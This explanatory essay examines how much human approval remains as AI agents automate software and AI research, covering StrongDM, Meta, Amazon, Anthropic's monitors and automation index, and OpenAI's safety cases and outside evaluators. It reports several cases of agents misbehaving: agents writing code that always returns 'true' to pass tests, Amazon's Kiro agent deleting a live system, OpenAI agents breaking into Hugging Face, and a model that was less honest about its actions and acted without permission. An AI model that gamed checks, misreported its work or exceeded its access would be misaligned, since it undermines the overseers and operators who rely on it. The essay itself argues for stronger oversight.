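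StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to companies' systems, went further. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says that people on the company's AI team must not write or review code. They instead describe what the software should do and in which situations. The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents cheated by writing code that always returned "true". The team then moved to scenarios, which describe a user's whole task, and often keeps them outside the code that the agents can edit. A model estimates what share of the runs would satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real ones.

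Keeping the scenarios away from the agents is sound, for the same reason that a loop shouldn't edit its own test. But McCarthy gives no measurements of how often the finished software fails. If an imitation of Slack differs from the real service, the product can pass every scenario and still break. A model that judges satisfaction may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Checking by machine also costs money. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage, which would pay for ten hours of expert review at $100 an hour, although the $1,000 also covers writing the code.

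Outsiders had doubts about both accounts. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, asked how dropping review could be sensible when language models make mistakes that no person would. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objected that the software is security infrastructure, and that existing rules weren't written for code that no human reviewer takes responsibility for. A response to OpenAI on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, argued for directing human input to where it matters most rather than trying to eliminate it.

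The accounts are more convincing about how to build software than about how to approve it. They show that small teams of skilled engineers can produce working software this way, and that tests can capture much of what a reviewer knows. Whether the tests catch enough depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it. An employee who finds a broken button in an internal tool reports it the same day, but a customer who receives a wrong but plausible refusal may never complain.

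### Meta and Amazon

Large companies have also shifted some approvals from people to automated systems. The NPR article *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, May 2025) reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its product risk assessments, which check, for example, whether a new feature could violate privacy or harm minors. Previously, human assessors had to approve a feature before it could reach users. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks for a review.

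Meta disputed this description. It told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", although internal documents showed that it was considering automating decisions in sensitive areas such as youth risk and AI safety. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told the privacy association IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and explained that the software applies rules that people write in advance. Issues that the software flags or that no rule covers go to a person.

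Both accounts can be mostly true. People at Meta may set the rules while nobody examines a particular launch, much as the FDA authorizes a plan for future changes to a medical device. Deciding which cases are routine is the difficult part. According to Allyn and Bond, product teams now largely make that choice, and Meta evaluates them partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told NPR that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

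Meta has since presented the change as a success. Protti (2026), the company's compliance chief, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI usually does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year and wants manual work to be the fallback. It told NPR that it audits the automated decisions, but Protti gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews became more accurate or only faster. According to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, Meta also cut more than 100 jobs in those teams in October 2025, which leaves fewer people to do the audits.

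Amazon seemed to move in the opposite direction. In March 2026 its retail site had four serious incidents in a week, including an outage of nearly six hours. The Financial Times then reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, on a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's technology. According to the report, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

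Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false, and said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Treadwell's note also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The outages and the one incident with an AI tool are not in dispute, but the sign-off rule is, so it should not be cited as settled Amazon policy.

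The reported rule may not have helped. Amazon says that an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that its systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. A rule about AI-written code would not have applied. Even under a broader rule, a senior engineer who trusted the same wiki might have agreed with the advice. Correcting the wiki and limiting how far one mistake can spread would address the causes more directly. Sign-off also takes up senior engineers' time. If eight junior engineers each submit two changes a day, and each change takes 15 minutes to check, a senior engineer who checks them all spends four hours a day on it.

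Amazon's cloud division did add a human check after a separate outage in December 2025. According to Financial Times sources cited by GeekWire, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of a live system, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad access permissions. The Stack reports that the company has since required peer review for access to production systems. This check is narrower than a sign-off on every AI-assisted change, and it applies where a mistake can disrupt a live service.

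Meta removed reviews that slowed its launches, and Amazon added one after an outage. The two cases show how companies respond to pressure, but they are poor evidence about how much review is right, because neither company has published failure rates from before and after its change.

### Blame without control

Human approval can also fail by protecting the company instead of its customers. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compared the people who supervise automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened. After the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, one of Elish's cases, public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although the autopilot had suddenly handed them control in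 a confusing situation that years of automated flying had left them poorly prepared for.

An approver with 11 minutes per change could easily end up in this position. If 2 percent of 800 monthly changes are harmful and the approver catches 60 percent of those, six or seven harmful changes still go live each month with the approver's signature. A manager who investigates one will find that signature and a test report in which the problem looks obvious in hindsight. The approver's other 799 decisions that month, and the manager's own decision to allow only 11 minutes, are less visible.

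Amazon drew a similar complaint over its outages. It attributed them to user error and access settings, and Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* accused it of defending its AI tools more vigorously than its engineers. Elish's description only partly fits this case, because the engineers in the December outage had some real control, since they could have withheld the agent's access, and Amazon also admitted faults in its own systems.

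A company should hold an approver responsible only if it can show that the person had enough time, saw the relevant evidence and could refuse without being punished for the delay. If any of these was missing, whoever designed the process should be held responsible for the result.

### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers learn to recognize mistakes by doing the work themselves. If agents answer the customers and draft the help articles, the retailer's experts get less practice, and new employees may never learn the skill. He et al. cite researchers who argue that sustained reliance on AI can erode people's ability to evaluate and debug its output.

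The clearest measurement comes from a medical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), of four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward. The comparison was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

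A company may not notice that its human reviewers have become worse until the automated checks fail and people have to take over. The retailer could have each reviewer answer customers without AI for a few hours a month. If this takes 10 of the 150 hours, the reviewers will have time for 20 fewer half-hour reviews.

### Remedies and their costs

The most promising remedy is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets software approve individual coding steps but personally reviews anything that affects other teams. The retailer could likewise group 800 small edits into 40 batches of 20, which would give a reviewer 3 hours and 45 minutes for each batch. The edits in a batch should address the same problem, so the reviewer has to understand it only once.

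Approving edits in batches makes errors harder to isolate. If each edit has a 2 percent chance of being harmful, a batch of 20 has a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one harmful edit. A reviewer who rejects the whole batch delays about 19 good edits. If the harm appears only after release, engineers need about five rounds of testing to find its source, assuming they rule out half of the remaining edits each time. Edits that can't be tested separately, or that touch refunds or permissions, should stay out of batches.

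The retailer can detect when review has stopped working by planting faulty changes and measuring how many the reviewers catch, but precise measurement takes a lot of review time. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing that the catch rate has fallen from 80 to 60 percent, the retailer needs about 84 faulty changes in each period that it compares. At half an hour each, that is 42 hours of review per period, more than a quarter of the review time available in a month. Spreading the planted changes over several months would make the workload manageable, but a decline would then go unnoticed for longer. The retailer should also compare catch rates at the start and end of a session, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse as the requests piled up. It should use the results to shorten sessions or reduce queues before using them to rank employees, because ranking will lead reviewers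 to reject good changes to be safe.

Limiting the number of proposals preserves reviewers' time for each decision. The retailer could let agents submit 200 changes a month and make them stop drafting once a week's worth is waiting. It would lose the value of the 600 changes that nobody sees. The loss is smaller if the agents submit the most useful changes, but then their ranking determines what people consider, and an agent might rank easy wording edits above a fix for an awkward fault in the refund tool. A person should read a few of the discarded proposals each month to check for this.

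Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the loop. This means blocking further releases while customers continue to use the last approved version of the agent. Claude Code has a small automatic version of this safeguard. It returns to asking the user after its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The retailer could stop releases when reviewers miss too many planted errors, when the queue exceeds two weeks, or when a reviewer sees something nobody can explain.

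Stopping the loop also costs money. If each day of delay costs $50 per change, as in the earlier example, and 50 changes go live a week late, the pause costs 50 × 7 × $50 = $17,500. One faulty refund rule costs $20,000, so a stop that prevents even one such error saves more than it costs, while a false alarm loses the full $17,500. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of releases will tend to see every stop as a false alarm. The company should therefore give the power to stop the loop to someone it does not judge by the loop's speed.

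## Which decisions stay with people at AI developers

The retailer's loop changes a support agent but not the agents that find failures and draft repairs. At a company that develops AI models, the product being improved also does the repair work. Anthropic's model Claude writes code and runs experiments for the next version of Claude, which will help build the one after it. A mistake in one model can therefore carry over into its successors, and the people reviewing the work may be unable to judge it.

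Suppose a model scores answers for its successor's training and gives confident ones slightly higher scores. The successor learns to sound more confident, and may favor confidence even more when it scores answers for the next model. If 1 percent of the first model's answers are falsely confident and the share grows by half with each generation, it passes 5 percent after four generations. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it would see a rise of at most 1.7 points each time. Testing every model on the same expert-labeled cases would show the whole increase.

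Undoing a mistake is also harder for an AI developer. The retailer can restore an old prompt in a minute, but when a developer withdraws a faulty model, the training data and scores the model produced remain, and newer models may already have learned from them. In its training guidelines, published in September 2026, OpenAI asks developers to track every such use of a model so that they can remove its influence later, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Reading the data would not be enough to find that influence, because in the experiments on subliminal learning, traits passed between models through text that looked harmless.

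An experienced employee can usually tell whether a refund was right, but the effects of a new training method may appear only after an expensive training run. Standard tests can also become too easy to be informative. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to about one in six similar employees could have disagreed, at 95 percent confidence.

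Developers call the most advanced stage of this process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree on what the term means. Mint reported that some use it for any feedback from AI into the next model, and others only for AI that improves itself without people. The looser kind began years ago, because programmers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthropic says the stricter kind has not happened yet.

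### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates research and development work on a scale created by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

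- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- **AL5, fully autonomous:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, builds and tests a solution, and deploys it.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

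To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method that would let other developers publish comparable figures.

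Rating errors matter because so much of the work is at AL3, just below the "leads" level, AL4. If the rater wrongly moved one AL3 task in ten up to AL4, the measured share at AL4 would be 26 percent when the true share was about 19 percent. The same error would not explain the rise since February, unless Claude did very little work at AL3 then. Anthropic could measure the error by having outside researchers rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

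Even if the 26 percent figure is correct, it doesn't show how much faster research has become. If that share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise the work Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also speeds up work at AL3.

#### What supervision consists of

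Supervising agents can mean automated monitoring as well as human review. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second monitor examines completed work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. People receive about 50 of the highest-priority cases.

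Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. About one in every one to two million therefore reaches a person this way. Researchers also see what their own agents produce, so this isn't the only human checking at Anthropic. But the 50 cases, like the retailer's flagged conversations, can't show how much the monitors miss.

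### OpenAI's research intern and MiniMax's M2.7

OpenAI also measures its progress toward automated research, but in a different way. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, it announced that it had an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, gave its own account when it released its model M2.7 in 2026. All the figures below come from the companies themselves:

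| | Anthropic | OpenAI | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Leads 26 percent of research and development work | Carries out defined tasks, some worth a few days of a researcher's time | Handles 30 to 50 percent of a research workflow |
| What people do | Supervise the work that Claude leads | Set priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, decide whether to scale, pause or deploy | Make the critical decisions |
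| How the company measured it | One Claude model investigated the tasks and another rated them | An AI classifier judged whether agents succeeded at tasks | The company's own estimate |

The percentages are not comparable because one is a share of a company's work and another is a share of one kind of workflow. OpenAI's claim is about task length.

OpenAI has the best data on how much help the agents need. Over the six months before the post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also doesn't show what the interventions were, so answering one question about a file name would count the same as rescuing a failing experiment. The figure is good evidence that long tasks usually still involve a person, but it doesn't show how often the agents would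 have failed alone.

The company also sorted its agents' output by type of work. High-level planning was a minimal share, while writing code, giving technical help and monitoring training runs had all grown. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still choose what to work on. But the company measured output in tokens, and stating a decision takes few of them. An instruction like "Try the smaller model first" could determine the next million tokens of code. An agent could therefore influence many decisions while planning remained a small share of its output.

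In August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a full day to the count.

MiniMax describes an improvement loop that ran without people. An early version of M2.7 worked on a programming agent's harness for more than 100 rounds. In each round it analyzed failures, edited the code, ran an evaluation and kept or reversed the change. Its changes included a check that stops the agent from repeating the same steps and an instruction to look for a bug in other files after fixing it in one. MiniMax reported a 30 percent improvement on its internal tests. Part of that gain may be luck, since the loop chose among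 so many attempts.

All three companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, so they may prefer measures that show rapid progress. They also have reason to emphasize human control, because customers and regulators want it.

### Who set the problem and who judged the answer

Experiments with research agents show more clearly which parts of the work still need people. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that agents had mitigated ten alignment failures, cases of a model acting against its developers' intentions. Once someone has identified such a failure, researchers can measure a repair by counting how often the failure still occurs and checking that the model has not become worse at other things.

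In April 2026, Anthropic tested agents on a similarly well-defined problem, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. Researchers chose the problem and the measure, which was how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong one each method recovered. The agents recovered 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for human researchers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People then had to check whether the agents' best method worked outside the test. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 in its own training system.

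Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on less defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. People had again chosen the questions, and the original authors judged the results because no score could determine whether an answer was a worthwhile contribution. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

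These are only two cases, and researchers who have their own answer to a question may judge a different answer harshly. A stronger test would mix the agents' papers with papers by people and hide who wrote each one. Still, the contrast with the other experiments makes sense. When a problem has a score, an agent can make hundreds of attempts and keep the best. Without a score, it has to recognize which of its results matter, and the agents in these two cases were judged to lack that ability.

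For now, an agent's success at repairing a failure it was told about is poor evidence that it can decide which failures deserve attention. The three experiments suggest that a developer should test agents separately on carrying out research, choosing problems and judging results before handing over all three. They don't show that people will remain better than agents at deciding which failures matter.

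### Letting agents edit the improvement procedure

Some researchers are already letting AI systems handle more of the self-improvement process. The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own code but not the process that chose among its versions. Meta's *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by combining two agents in one program that can edit itself. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself, including the instructions it follows when drafting changes.

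Suppose an ordinary loop drafts edits but keeps no record of the ones that failed. A meta agent could add that record so that later rounds avoid repeating them. Meta's system made changes of this kind to itself, adding a lasting memory and a way to track its performance, and these improvements also helped in new subject areas.

This moves the boundary because people no longer write the method for producing changes. They can still control the tests and the computing budget, and those controls matter more when the method can change. The approver would see better edits if the retailer's agents learned to draft them, but would no longer know whether the edits were better if the agents could also change which results appear in the approval file.

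Companies differ on how far to automate AI development. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that people were "getting less and less in the loop" in developing xAI's Grok models, and that the process might become fully automated by the end of the year and no later than 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, has argued instead for powerful systems that remain within limits. These statements of intent don't show what any of the companies can do.

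### Approving a training run

An AI developer has to make some decisions before it has a finished model to test. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a high score. A model may learn to cheat or may damage other systems during this training. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused RL training of its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards.

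On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any RL run of a frontier model. Ideally the document would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers of other safety-critical systems, such as nuclear plants, have long used safety cases. OpenAI describes matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve.

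The proposed approval process has several steps, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team writes the case. It has to cover how training discourages bad behavior, how the company contains the model and how it monitors the run.
2. Someone outside that team writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
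3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security flaw, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run.

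Agents help prepare the evidence, but people decide whether the argument is good enough. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that agents would help clean up the training data, alongside manual review.

This gate has two strengths that the retailer's lacks: the reviewers can refuse, and they receive the best argument against approval as well as the case for it. The dissent report is probably the most valuable part, because a reviewer who reads only the training team's case is likely to miss whatever the team missed.

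Adding vetoes helps less than it seems to. If three reviewers each independently catch 60 percent of unsafe runs, together they catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. But if they all rely on the same file and overlook the same gaps, they still catch only 60 percent. Their incentives also differ, since a head of research usually wants the run to go ahead. OpenAI proposes to hold senior leaders responsible for the safety case in their performance reviews, which could help if the company doesn't punish them for delays.

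The guidelines cover only RL training, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. In November it described a broader process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, so it is not clear that either must do so every time.

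#### When a developer refuses

OpenAI has shown that it can refuse a release. In September it canceled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes acted without asking for permission. The cancellation is better evidence than a written policy because OpenAI gave up a product launch, but it doesn't show how many faults the tests miss. The decision also didn't end work on the model, since OpenAI hopes to train later versions from the same base.

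Stopping one project also doesn't necessarily slow research. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved most of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2 percent.

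A gate on single models helps if the danger lies in one model, but does little if research as a whole is moving faster than people can check it. For that case, the think tank IFP proposes that policymakers set thresholds for automated research in advance. A developer that passed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other uses, such as running existing models and building applications. The difficulty is choosing a threshold that someone outside the company can measure.

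### Outside evaluators

If a developer writes the safety case, runs the tests and approves the result, outsiders have to trust its claim that the process works. Anthropic therefore plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. They would check safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the automation index.

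On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe how they affected its findings. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic researchers were quite uncertain about it.

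The redactions may be reasonable, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the problem worse. But they mean readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR doesn't profit from the models, but readers still can't check the reasoning.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each will do:

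| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including what existing tests may have missed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Work like Apollo's at OpenAI could improve the evidence in a safety case. Apollo will have a team of six there for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

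Critics object that this is less than OpenAI promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's plan and give evaluators the access of an employee. The evaluators have no access to Slack, can talk only to certain people and are there for a limited time. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. The researchers have their own dispute with OpenAI, but the limits on access are in the agreements themselves.

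None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the most important gap. An evaluator can judge a test excellent even if the company ignores its result. To learn whether the human gate works, an evaluator would have to see a sample of past decisions, including what the reviewers knew, what warnings the dissent report contained and whether anyone used a veto.

OpenAI has also proposed rules that would apply to its competitors. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at successive thresholds before continuing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint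 standards body for early 2027. A shared rule would reduce the pressure on an approver who fears that a competitor will release first, but only if someone verifies that each company obeys it.

### Are human gates enough?

The argument for relying on human gates for now is that agents still need people at those points. People choose the priorities at OpenAI, researchers step in during most long tasks, and Anthropic has found no area where Claude works alone. A company can also refuse a release, as OpenAI did. On this view, developers should improve their existing gates and track whether agents start to need less help.

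The main objection is that people may keep the formal decision but lose the ability to make it well. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says human code review has already become the bottleneck in its work. If agents also prepare the tests and summarize the results, a reviewer may have no independent reason to say no. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, says development speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. An approval step that is adequate this year could therefore fail before anyone redesigns it.

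Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that self-improvement will become a runaway process. He accepts that models help to build better models, but argues that self-improvement is "lossy", meaning that too much of each gain is lost before it can produce the next. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes that earlier attempts to have models improve new AI systems brought minor gains and no big creative leaps.

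A simple calculation shows what this disagreement is about. Suppose the first round of automation raises the speed of research by 30 percentage points, and each later round adds a fixed fraction r of the gain before it. The total gain is

**30 + 30r + 30r² + … = 30 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1**

With r = 0.7, the gains add up to 100 points, so research never becomes more than twice as fast as it was at the start. With r = 1.1, each gain is larger than the last, and the total keeps growing until something else, such as a chip shortage, stops it. Lambert in effect argues that r is below 1, but nobody has measured it. A rising share of work led by Claude doesn't show whether r is below 1, because the share could rise in either case.

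Lambert's argument is plausible, since faster coding does little for a project that needs more computing power or needs someone to choose a better question. But it doesn't address the worry about review. If research levelled off at twice its former speed, the same number of reviewers would still have twice as much to check. A hidden fault could also pass from one model to the next whether the loop is slow or fast.

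The evidence supports keeping people in charge of research priorities, tests, training runs and releases, because agents have not yet shown that they can make these choices well. There is much weaker evidence on whether the people in charge catch most of the serious mistakes. AI developers could measure this as the retailer did, by planting known faults in research results and safety cases and counting how many their reviewers catch. A company that plans to automate more of its research should publish that number alongside the share of work its models lead.
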